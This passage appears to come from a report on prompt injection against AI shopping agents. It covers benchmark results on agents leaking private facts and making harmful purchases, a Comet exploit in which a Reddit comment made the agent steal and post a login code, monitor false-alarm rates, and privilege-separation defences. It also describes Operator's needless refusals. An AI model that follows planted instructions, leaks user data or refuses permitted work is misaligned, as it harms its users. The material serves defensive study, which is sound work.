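In a separate test with 25 conversations of up to five exchanges, the agent responded to a user who raised objections. This time the provider's aim was sometimes something other than a sale, such as attendance at an event or an unpaid duty. Full agreement rose from 8% to 24%, or from only two conversations to six. The agent's own behaviour changed much more clearly. It supported the provider's aim in 92% of conversations, up from 32%.

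All the users were language models reading synthetic profiles. Real shoppers may be more sceptical, or may approve without reading the explanation. The researchers also used known types of planted instruction and didn't try to get them past any defence. Their figures measure what happens once a planted instruction works on an agent, not how often one would work on the newest agents.

### Conversations with a seller's agent

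A seller's agent can ask for information over several turns and give a reason each time. *CONVERSE*, by Gomaa and colleagues, contains 864 such attacks on 12 invented users who are planning trips, buying homes or arranging insurance. The seller's agent tries to learn private facts in 611 of the attacks, and in the other 253 it tries to get the user's agent to take an unwanted action, such as buying an unnecessary extra, cancelling an appointment or sending a harmful email.

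The researchers tested seven models in the travel tasks:

| Model | Private facts disclosed | Harmful action or purchase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.51% | 55.32% |
| Grok 3 | 67.97% | 42.86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.16% | 32.58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.77% | 4.35% |
| o3-mini | 53.39% | 17.71% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.52% | 2.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.56% | 18.95% |

Claude Sonnet 4 rarely took a harmful action but disclosed private facts in more than half of the attacks. Every model disclosed private facts more often than it took harmful actions. Answering questions is part of the job in these conversations, but cancelling a user's medical appointment is not.

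The models that leaked the least private information were also less useful. In the privacy tests, Claude Haiku 3.5 completed 65% of the required parts of a travel plan, compared with 97% for GPT-5. A model that gives up early has fewer chances to leak information, so its low leak rate partly reflects weaker ability.

Leaks were most frequent when the outside agent needed some version of the information. In the insurance and home-buying tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 gave too much detail in 91% to 94% of attacks seeking facts that it should have shared only in general terms. It disclosed 58% to 72% of the facts unrelated to the task. A model that always refuses to discuss location couldn't get a delivery price for the coffee, so it has to limit the detail it shares instead of withholding the information entirely.

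Attempts to sell GPT-5 unwanted extras succeeded 48% to 66% of the time, depending on the domain. Of the tests, this one most resembles buying from an ordinary shop, where the extra might be a subscription or a grinder. However, a coffee seller has less reason than an insurer to ask about someone's health or savings, and the agent may not have access to that information. The tests also used models from 2024 and 2025, with simulated user data and a simulated outside agent.

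### What researchers have found on live websites

Three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse: planted text found on a real website, a test in which an agent follows such text, and a case in which a customer loses money. Web scans provide the first kind, and the experiments in imitation shops, where the payments weren't real, provide the second.

The 15,387 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected had little to do with shopping. More than half, 8,894, were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. 4,093 were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. A further category, manipulating reputations, had 1,521 instructions, including 502 to give positive reviews. The categories overlap because one text can serve several purposes.

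In one test, 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions and followed those instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small open models followed them in 4.2% of runs, and commercial models of undisclosed size did so in 0.6%. The commercial models also pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of their runs.

That 0.6% and StakeBench's 41.67% come from very different tests. Khodayari and colleagues used text already on the web, much of it crude and none of it adapted to the task, while Wang and colleagues wrote reviews to influence a purchase. The summarising models also had no shop account and couldn't buy anything. The low figure suggests that the text on the web in October 2025 was mostly harmless to good models, but it is weak evidence of how often a competent attacker with a product to sell would succeed.

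Google scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known prompt-injection patterns. It used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, SecurityWeek reports. It found pranks, search-engine tricks, attempts to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance for them and some malicious text. One page tried to make an assistant delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most of the writers seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks, and they weren't using the advanced methods known from research.

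Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase is hard to interpret because, as Khodayari and colleagues note, Google published no estimate of how common planted instructions are overall, so the total could still be very small. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint, like Google, found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but did see the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

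Microsoft found that companies had tried to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. These attempts are more relevant to the coffee order than most of what the scans found, because the companies had something to sell. But the attempts don't show that the notes led to any sales.

An archive of web pages can't show whether an agent read a page, followed its instructions and paid. To connect a loss with planted text, an investigator would need the order, the user's original request and a copy of what the agent saw at the time. A shopper who receives a mediocre product is unlikely to investigate. The lack of documented losses in these scans is only weak evidence that no one has lost money.

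Both scans also used pages from before March 2026, months before Muse and ChatGPT Wallet appeared, so attackers now have more to gain from misleading an agent than they did at the time of the scans.

### Flaws in Perplexity's Comet

Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on finished products. In August 2025, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib published *Agentic Browser Security*, which describes a flaw in Comet, a Perplexity browser that can shop on Amazon. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

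The cause was the one Willison had described in 2022. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, it passed the page's text to the model without properly separating it from the user's request. In the demonstration, a Reddit comment made the assistant look up the user's email address, request a login code for their Perplexity account and read the code in their open mailbox. The assistant then posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

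Browsers normally stop one website from reading another, so a Reddit comment can't open someone's email. Comet's agent could open the user's email because it was working with their logged-in sessions, even though the user had asked only for a summary. A session at a shop could have been misused in the same way.

Perplexity released a first fix within days of Brave's report in July. Brave tested it and found it incomplete. A later version appeared to solve the problem, and Brave published its account. Further tests then showed that attacks of this kind could still work, and Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity again.

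In October 2025 the same researchers described a related weakness in how Comet handled screenshots. A page could contain text almost too faint for a person to see, and when the user asked a question about a screenshot of the page, the model received that text along with the question.

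## Training the model and filtering what it reads

Agent makers guard against attacks like those on Comet by training the model to ignore instructions in page content. They also run filters that look for such instructions before the model acts on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do both.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Developers train a model to rank instructions by their source. The maker's standing instructions come first and the user's request second. The model should treat text from web pages as information, not as instructions. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. If the user tells the agent to skip an approval that the maker requires, the agent should still ask for it. If a review contains the same instruction, the agent should ignore it and continue with the order.

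An agent can't finish an order without following some of the directions on the page. A useful training example therefore includes the standing instructions, the user's request, the pages opened so far, and a way to judge what the model does next. The four example cases are invented.

| Text the agent reads | User's request | Rewarded | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review with an instruction to use a different delivery address | Order two bags of ground coffee | Ordering to the user's own address | Changing the address, or abandoning the order |
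| The shop's direction to choose whole bean or ground | The same | Choosing ground | Treating the direction as an attack |
| A review with the advice to get the dark roast | The same | Considering it as one buyer's opinion | Buying the dark roast because the advice is worded as a command |
| An email from a friend with a delivery address | Send the coffee to the address in my friend's email | Using that address | Refusing to use it |

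Training usually has two parts. In supervised learning, the developer gives the model good responses to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. A simple score for the coffee order would be

R = T × (1 − A),

where T is 1 if the agent completes the user's task correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 if the agent carries out the planted instruction. The model earns the reward only by finishing the order and leaving the attacker's instruction alone. If the score were just 1 − A, a model that did nothing would get full marks.

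Developers also need a supply of attacks that still work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In this kind of training, the attacker looks for planted text that the current model follows, the developer trains the model on those cases, and the attacker tries again. In December 2025, OpenAI similarly released an adversarially trained model for its Atlas browser after finding a new class of attacks in its own tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

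The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), doubt that a model can enforce a ranking. They argue that a language model has no mechanism for marking which tokens carry privileges, so an attacker can claim a higher rank. Ye and colleagues' measurements support this argument. Training makes a model less likely to accept a false claim of rank but can't rule it out, so developers have to measure how much protection it gives.

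### What over-caution costs

A model can also learn too much suspicion. An agent that stops whenever a review sounds bossy will leave many orders unfinished.

OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, shows how large this drawback can be. On a test where higher scores mean fewer needless refusals, Operator scored 55%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, its underlying model. OpenAI had tuned Operator to be especially cautious for its first release. Four months later, it moved Operator to a newer model, o3. Needless refusals fell from 30% to 13% on a different test, made for agents, according to an addendum to the o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025). Both tests concern users' own requests, so they don't measure how often Operator mistook a shop's ordinary directions for planted text. But they do show that a developer can make an agent appear safer by making it refuse work it should do.

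### Three places to put a filter

The filter that takes the least computation runs before any model reads the page. The agent's software can work out how a browser would display the text, then remove programmers' comments and any text that matches its background colour, has zero size or sits off the screen. It can also delete invisible characters. In the coffee order, this filter would remove a white-on-white sentence from the seller's description.

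Removing hidden text could by itself eliminate most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected. It would also remove some useful text that an agent may need, such as labels for screen readers and delivery terms that appear only after a click. It would not stop dishonest reviews that are visible on the page. An attacker who notices the filter can switch to visible text, although people then have a chance of seeing it.

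Another filter is a second model that reads the page before the agent's model does and estimates whether it contains an instruction aimed at the agent. If the second model flags a passage, the software can delete it, block the page or pass the content on with a warning. Anthropic runs checks of this kind, which it calls prompt injection probes, on tool results before the agent's model acts on them.

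Google DeepMind (2025) tested several related methods while preparing Gemini 2.5. One was paraphrasing, in which software rewrites the outside text in the hope of weakening any planted instruction. Another was a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. This can catch strings of odd characters, but it is likely to miss a fluent review on a coffee page, because the model rates such text as probable. The simpler defences reduced the success of basic attacks that had not been adapted to them.

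Schneier and Raghavan object that a separate model doubles what an attacker can aim at. That is true if the second model has powers of its own, but a filter that can only answer "suspicious" or "not suspicious" can't order anything, so an attacker who fools it gains no more than they would have without it. The greater danger is that developers trust the filter and relax the other protections.

The third kind of filter runs throughout the task. Operator had a monitor that examined the current screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible planted instruction. This suited Operator, which worked from screenshots, but an agent that reads the accessibility tree also needs a filter for the tree. Google's Chrome agent also has real-time threat detection and marking that directs the model to prefer the user's instructions over the page's.

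### Operator's figures

OpenAI reported separate results for Operator's model and its monitor in January 2025, before most agent makers had published anything comparable. It tested the model on 31 scenarios in which earlier versions had followed a planted instruction at least once. The model was susceptible in 62% of them without protection, 47% with warnings added to its instructions, and 23% in its final version with all its own protections.

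That is still about seven of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI reviewed them by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning, and the monitor caught that one. The test could overstate or understate the risk, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had once worked, which makes them harder than typical web pages, but it also knew about them while it was improving the model.

The o3 version scored 20% on the same test, down from 23%. The test had only 31 scenarios, so the difference is about one scenario, too small to show that the newer model was safer. In mid-2025, OpenAI still used the same monitor to check the screen for planted text and described it as the primary layer of defence.

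OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 attacks from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break a system. The monitor missed one, a borderline case that Operator didn't fall for. During one such session, new attacks exposed gaps in the monitor, and OpenAI raised the share it caught from 79% to 99% in a day. This speed is an advantage of filters, because retraining the agent's main model takes much longer. But the 99% describes attacks OpenAI had already seen. Even for attacks of the same kind, one miss in 77 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

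### How many alarms are false

A filter can miss an attack, or raise a false alarm by flagging harmless content. Two common measures of these errors are recall, which is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and precision, which is the share of its alarms that are real attacks.

OpenAI reported 99% recall and 90% precision for the monitor. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test, and OpenAI's test contained far more of them than ordinary shopping does. The false-alarm rate on harmless screens is the figure that applies to real use. In normal use of Operator, the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 such screens, or 0.34%.

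Let b be the share of screens that contain an attack, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The table applies the monitor's results to a million screens for two values of b. One is the invented rate of 1 in 1,000 from the earlier example, and the other is the 8 per million that Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages.

| In one million screens | Attack on 1 in 1,000 | Attack on 8 per million |
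|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 8 |
| Attacks caught | 987 | about 8 |
| False alarms | 3,353 | 3,357 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 23% | 0.2% |

At the lower rate, it would take more than 400 pauses to find one attack. The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, and its alarms become less informative only because there are fewer attacks to find.

If the coffee order takes 40 screens and false alarms occur independently at a rate of 0.34% per screen, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0034)^40, or about 13%. The monitor would therefore interrupt roughly one harmless order in eight. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on certain sites, so some users would see many and others none. Users who have already dismissed many false alarms have little reason to read the next alarm carefully.

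A developer can raise the threshold for an alarm, but then the filter misses more attacks. OpenAI chose high recall for Operator. A developer can also send flagged screens to a slower, more accurate model and interrupt the user only if that model also flags them. This takes more computing and adds a short delay, which is reasonable when only one screen in 300 needs the extra check.

### The results from late 2026

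Newer models resist prompt injection much better than Operator did, but the published rates depend heavily on the attack method. VentureBeat compared developers' documents in June 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate grew with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks. It found no published prompt-injection figures for Google's Gemini 3 models.

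The browser test in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is the closest to the coffee order. Professional testers developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used those attacks on newer models in 110 environments. The attacker had ten attempts in each. The agent always encountered the planted text, so the results don't account for the chance of never encountering an attack.

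Without the extra safeguards, 2.64% of attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 10 of the 110 environments. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attempt succeeded. Those safeguards include a check that blocks dangerous actions as well as the filter on incoming content, so the result can't be attributed to the filter alone. If the 110 environments count as independent trials, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of environments. The testers also hadn't adapted their attacks to Fable 5.1.

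Of the 29 successful attacks, 21 came from the roughly 16% of attempts that an older model answered. Anthropic passes a request to an older model when a separate filter suspects that it involves cybersecurity or biology. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when an older model answered and less than 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 did. A plain coffee order should seldom trigger the filter, but the result shows that a safeguard against one danger can weaken protection against another.

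In Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, after being optimised on those same scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), with or without the filter. Those two were in different scenarios, so a persistent attacker got through in two of the 14. The per-scenario figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

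Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of fixed attacks, selected because they worked on many models. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, and the attackers' aims include data theft and unauthorised payments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models have all taken versions of it:

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | Protection during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | No filters specific to prompt injection |
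| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI's safeguards enabled |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Public version, possibly with safeguards |

The Google result comes from Anthropic's card, and Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, though Gray Swan ran the tests. OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's had 1,804, so the tests are similar but not identical. Fable 5.1's rate for computer use alone was 4.1%, four times its average. Computer use is the part of the benchmark most relevant to an agent that orders through store pages.

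GPT-6 Astra matters for shopping because OpenAI's dots ran on it when the company added them to the system card in late September. Astra's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was more than two-thirds lower than the 27.0% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The remaining 0.21% is an average over individual queries, and OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts the attacker had per scenario. An automated attacker from the GPT-Red programme produced these attacks, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model, so Astra may have been unusually well prepared for the test.

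A better attacker can greatly raise the measured success rate. In Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan's first automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Filters lowered these rates to 0.39% and 18.21%. Both tests used the same model, so the 2.68% rate was due as much to the weakness of the first attacker as to the model's resistance. Coding differs from shopping, however, and Anthropic considers the test with the stronger attacker far more favourable to attackers than real conditions.

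Published defences that did well against fixed attacks have often failed when researchers adapted the attacks to them. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

New models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection than earlier ones. In the browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate was 6.04% for Claude Fable 5 and 0.28% for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from the same generation. In an analysis published by Simula, a Norwegian research institute, researchers found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection. They criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic has since released a further version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the results for 5.1 describe the previous model. A shopper whose agent switches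 to a new model can't assume that its resistance has stayed the same.

### Whether layers make attacks too expensive

Developers don't promise that any one of these defences will hold. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for its browser agent. In the Operator card, it described a layered approach in which each protection reduces the remaining risk, and called its checks on the agent's behaviour "speed bumps for potential attackers". Anthropic argues more specifically that an attack has to get past both a filter on what comes into the model and another on the actions going out.

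How much a filter adds to a trained model depends on whether the two fail on different attacks. If the model follows 2% of planted instructions and the filter misses 5%, only 0.1% succeed when the failures are unrelated. If the filter misses every text that misleads the model, 2% still succeed. A polite, plausible review could well get past both, because neither would detect anything unusual in it.

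Older results show that how well a filter works matters more than whether one is present. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. The original safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

Anthropic also argues that real attackers have a harder job than its testers because they don't know exactly which system they are facing, and because repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. This is convincing for an attack on one company's private agent, but less so for a shopping agent that anyone can subscribe to. A dishonest seller can point their own copy of the agent at their own product page and revise the text until the attack works. The agent maker may detect this, but other shoppers and the marketplace see nothing unusual.

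Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat describes tests from February 2026 in which a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have resisted every attempt, so persistence helps an attacker only where a weakness exists.

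Whether an attack pays depends on its scale as well as its success rate. It is worthwhile when

N × s × g > C,

where N is the number of agents that read the text, s the share that follow it, g the attacker's gain from each success and C the cost of producing a text that works. Better training and filters lower s and raise C. But N grows as more people shop through agents. If a roaster gains $3 from each diverted coffee order and 0.2% of agents follow its text, 10,000 visits bring in $60, which is hardly worth the trouble. A million visits bring in $6,000 from the same text.

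For an individual user, 0.2% is a small risk, but across millions of orders it produces a steady number of failures. The agent maker's best response is to update its filters quickly. If it can do so within a day, as OpenAI did with Operator's monitor, an attack text that works soon loses its value. But someone must first notice the attack, which is unlikely when the order looks normal.

The low rates also come from tests with a clear violation to detect, such as stolen data or an unauthorised payment. They are weak evidence of how well a model resists planted reviews meant to change its judgement of a product. GPT-5 hardly resisted such reviews in StakeBench, and nobody has shown that training or filters fix this weakness in the newest models. A filter strict enough to remove every false complaint that the $12 coffee arrives stale would also remove the true ones.

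## Keeping the part that reads apart from the part that acts

With training and filters, a single model still reads the reviews and places the order, so a malicious review that gets past these defences can influence any later step. Other defences split the job between a component that reads third-party text but cannot act and one that acts without reading that text. The safety of the order then depends much less on whether a model recognises an attack.

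### Plans and values

In the coffee order, the plan is to search, compare, put two bags in the cart, choose the user's home address and ask for approval. The values are details the plan needs, such as prices, delivery charges and ratings. The agent has to get values from outside content, since only the shop knows its prices, but the plan doesn't have to come from there because the user's request already determines most of it.

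*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two security properties. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone decides which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted content can't manipulate the details of those actions, such as the delivery address, or the values that determine which branch of the plan runs. A system can have the first property without the second, as most of the designs below do.

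If a review makes the agent open the user's email, it has changed the agent's plan, which Piet and colleagues compare to an attacker running their own code on someone's computer. Making the agent rate the $12 coffee 0 out of 10 changes only a value, which is more like altering a number in a program that otherwise runs as written. The agent still orders two bags of ground coffee, though perhaps worse ones.

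Jacob and colleagues trace this kind of privilege separation to a 2003 paper on operating systems. In that design, a privileged process did the sensitive work, and unprivileged processes could reach it only through a narrow interface. Willison applied the idea to language models in April 2023 with his dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request and holds the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable that the privileged model can pass along by name but can't read.

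This works well for summarising an email, because the privileged model can pass the summary to the user without reading it. For the coffee order, though, the privileged model could show the user a summary of the reviews but couldn't use them to choose a coffee. An opaque variable can also carry something harmful wherever the plan sends it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which planted text makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, and the unchanged plan then sends the reply.

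### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

In September 2025, Jacob and colleagues proposed type-directed privilege separation, which lets the acting model get some information from untrusted text. The quarantined model may return only four types of data, none of which can hold a sentence. The questions in this table are invented.

| Type | Question about the coffee | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
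| Integer | How strongly does this review support the coffee, from 0 to 10? | 8 |
| Decimal number | How many kilograms does a bag hold? | 0.25 |
| True or false | Does this buyer say that the coffee arrived stale? | False |
| Choice from a list | Is the complaint about taste, freshness, packaging or delivery? | Packaging |

The software rejects any answer that doesn't fit the required type. The designer writes the choices in advance, so an attacker can't add "buy ten bags" as an option. A long list of numbers could still spell out a sentence, one letter per number, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

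One shopping agent has a quarantined model score each review from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The two scores allow 121 different answers, fewer than the 128 characters in ASCII, the basic code for English text. A review can therefore pass on less information than a single character, however long it is. The acting model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

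Suppose the reviews from four honest buyers of the $12 coffee get support scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9, and a planted review gets a 0. The median of the five scores is still 8, while the mean drops to 6.4. In an ordinary agent, a planted review with a false recall warning can outweigh all the others, but here it counts as one bad review. Attackers have to outnumber the honest reviewers to set the median freely, although a smaller group can shift it a little. If a new coffee has no honest reviews, its seller needs only one fake, so the agent also needs to know how many reviews there are.

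Jacob and colleagues tested the design in WebShop, an imitation shop with about 1.2 million products, using 500 shopping requests and OpenAI's GPT-4o. WebShop has no reviews, so they had GPT-4o write some. For the attack, they added text to one review of the product that matched the request, to make the agent leave the page and buy something else. They ran each request five times and counted a task as completed, or an attack as successful, if that was the result in at least three runs. They also built an agent that schedules meetings by email and one that repairs software from bug reports.

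| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The two shopping agents completed 109 and 112 of the 500 requests, so the protection did not measurably reduce performance. But this is a weak test of what shoppers lose, because WebShop scores a purchase by whether it has the requested features and price. The reviews were added later, and an agent could do well without learning much from them. A user who wants the coffee that buyers like best depends on the reviews far more.

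Keeping an agent from reading third-party text can hurt its performance when the wording matters. In the bug-fixing test, the protected agent learned the type of bug and the suspicious lines of code, but it couldn't read the explanation in the report, and it fixed far fewer bugs.

The shopping design also protects too little of the product page for the coffee order, because it converts only the reviews and the acting model reads the rest directly. On a marketplace, the seller writes the title and description, and either could contain an instruction. A safer version would convert those too. The price, the weight, the delivery charge and the choice between ground coffee and whole beans all fit the permitted types.

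### Masking part of the page

Jacob and colleagues' design requires someone to decide in advance what to ask about each review. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the acting agent ask its own questions during the task. The software replaces each piece of untrusted text with a labelled placeholder. On the coffee page, the agent sees the menus, the buttons, the price and a row of boxes marked "review". It can pick a box, ask whether the buyer found the coffee stale and request a true-or-false answer. The quarantined model reads each box in a new context, so an instruction in one review can't affect how it reads another.

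The researchers tested this on ten websites they had built, including a shop, with 100 tasks and three models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The typical cost per task rose by between 5% and 84%, depending on the model and on whether the task required untrusted text. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attributed to the agent having less clutter. These runs contained no attacks, but the researchers also ran a separate test with planted instructions, in which every attack failed.

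The guarantee depends on someone marking the untrusted parts of each page correctly. Nikolić and colleagues expect honest site owners to do this, and they needed only 15 to 30 page rules per site to label Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects, by hand. They also had a language model infer the labels from the pages' structure with all the text removed. These labels were too unreliable for a guarantee, because text in any group of untrusted elements that the model misses goes straight to the acting agent. The model missed about 7% of these untrusted groups on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab, though none on Reddit.

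### Writing the program before reading the page

In May 2026, Piet and colleagues proposed a compile-and-execute approach that goes further, because the component that plans the order never sees a shop page. They assume that sellers, reviewers and advertisers may be hostile and can put text wherever the site allows it, but they trust the site's owner and the model's maker.

Before any order, someone builds an interface for the shop, a documented list of functions such as searching, fetching reviews and adding to the cart. Each function must expose the choices it involves. For example, a checkout function must let the program specify delivery and payment instead of setting them silently. Next, a model reads the user's request and the documentation and writes a program, which it may revise and test on made-up data. Finally, an interpreter runs the finished program without calling a model to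 decide what to do next.

A simplified program for the coffee order might look like this:

```
choices = []
for coffee in search("ground coffee"):
    total = 2 * coffee.price + coffee.delivery
    if coffee.is_ground and total < 30:
        score = median(rate(review) for review in coffee.reviews)
        choices.append((score, coffee))
best = top(choices)
cart = add_to_cart(best, quantity=2)
if cart.total < 30:
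    ask_user_then_pay(cart, address="home")
```

Only `rate` uses a language model while the program runs. It gives a quarantined model one review and accepts a number from 0 to 10. The program excludes the $13.50 coffee because its total is $32. A planted review can change its own score, but it can't change the quantity, the address or the price limit. It also can't make the agent open the user's email, because no line of the program does that.

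This protection requires the program to be complete before the first review arrives. An agent with the same functions that chose each call after reading the reviews could still add an unwanted product to the cart.

Building the interface also creates a risk. Many shops offer no suitable functions, so a developer might have a model explore the live site and write them. A planted review could then lead the model to hide an extra request inside the function that fetches reviews, and every later order would run it. Piet and colleagues want people to write these functions by hand or check them before use, but concede that nobody has yet made this checking practical across many changing sites.

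Six annotators examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, to find out how many would suit the method. For each task, they judged whether someone could write the whole program in advance if each site had a complete, trusted interface.

| Tasks | No language model needed at run time | Quarantined model needed | New plan needed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sites | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) | 0 |
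| The shop | 154 (80%) | 38 (20%) | 0 |

An agent needs a quarantined model to find the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots, because sellers describe the number of slots in different ways. It also needs one to choose a coffee by its reviews.

No agent ran these programs, so the percentages are not success rates. Benchmark tasks also need answers that can be checked automatically, which probably favours tasks with predictable steps. Most of the complete interfaces don't exist. WebArena's forum offers 16 functions, enough for only 33% of its 129 tasks. Piet and colleagues consider these missing interfaces the main obstacle.

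### Tracking where each value came from

A fixed program prevents new actions, but it can still put the wrong value into a planned one. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, deals with both problems. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as using a dual-LLM arrangement to protect the plan and capabilities to protect the data. These capabilities are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it, unlike Hardy's, which gave permission to use a file.

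The privileged model sees the user's request and the available tools, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. An interpreter runs the plan and keeps the tags up to date as values are combined. Before each tool call, it runs the relevant security policies, which are short functions that inspect the tags. The coffee order might use these:

| Value | Where it came from | What a policy could allow |
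|---|---|---|
| Home address | The user | Use as the delivery address, sent only to the shop |
| Price of $12 | The shop | Use in the budget check |
| Score for a review | The reviewer | Use in ranking the coffees |
| Address inside a review | The reviewer | No use as a delivery address |

Tags don't show whether a value is correct. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked a CaMeL agent that controlled a front door. The homeowner asked it to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL wrote the right plan, but text added to the message made the quarantined model return the attacker's ID, and the agent gave the attacker access. A policy against taking IDs from messages would have blocked the attack, but also the homeowner's request. The same problem arises if the user wants the coffee sent to an address in a friend's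 email.

Tags also have to track what influenced each decision. Suppose the user names two acceptable coffees, and the plan buys one if its review score is above 5 and the other if it isn't. Both names came from the user, so a simple tag shows no outside influence, even though a reviewer's score determined which coffee to buy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags which track data but ignore such branches don't protect every plan. *SPA* (2026) therefore proposes checking both data and branch dependencies across the whole plan before any of it takes effect.

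If the tags do follow branches, every purchase based on reviews carries the reviewers' tag, and the system must either accept their influence or ask the user. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent that asks. Site owners label each element of a page, and the agent sees variables in place of untrusted or private content. The agent can choose to read a review, but the software then treats all its later actions as influenced by that review, and the user must approve any click on a site where they may have an account. The agent could reorder a coffee by itself, for example, but it would need approval to buy one after reading its reviews.

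The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that an attacker could dictate the output of any model that read the attacker's text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES. With five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks. The masking design of Nikolić and colleagues passes typed answers to the agent without restricting what it does next, and 4.6% to 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against it. Those attacks supplied false values, so the difference in success rates is roughly the share of attacks that control-flow integrity does not stop in this test.

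SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task from an idealised user who always recognised an unsafe request. Piet and colleagues had warned that tracking labels would become impractical, because so many tasks require untrusted data that nearly everything ends up labelled as untrusted. The low number of approvals suggests that the problem is manageable on sites whose owners have labelled every element, but few real shops have done so.

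*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises CaMeL for a different reason, arguing that building one particular split between models into the architecture is rigid. This rigidity is most noticeable when the agent works from a screen. Foerster and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CaMeL, adapted it to an agent that looks at screenshots. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare in advance for cookie notices, failed clicks and other conditions. Plans for an earlier benchmark with well-defined tools averaged about 5 tool calls and 52 lines. The screen-based plans averaged 41 calls and 213 lines, and roughly half of a plan was fallbacks that didn't run.

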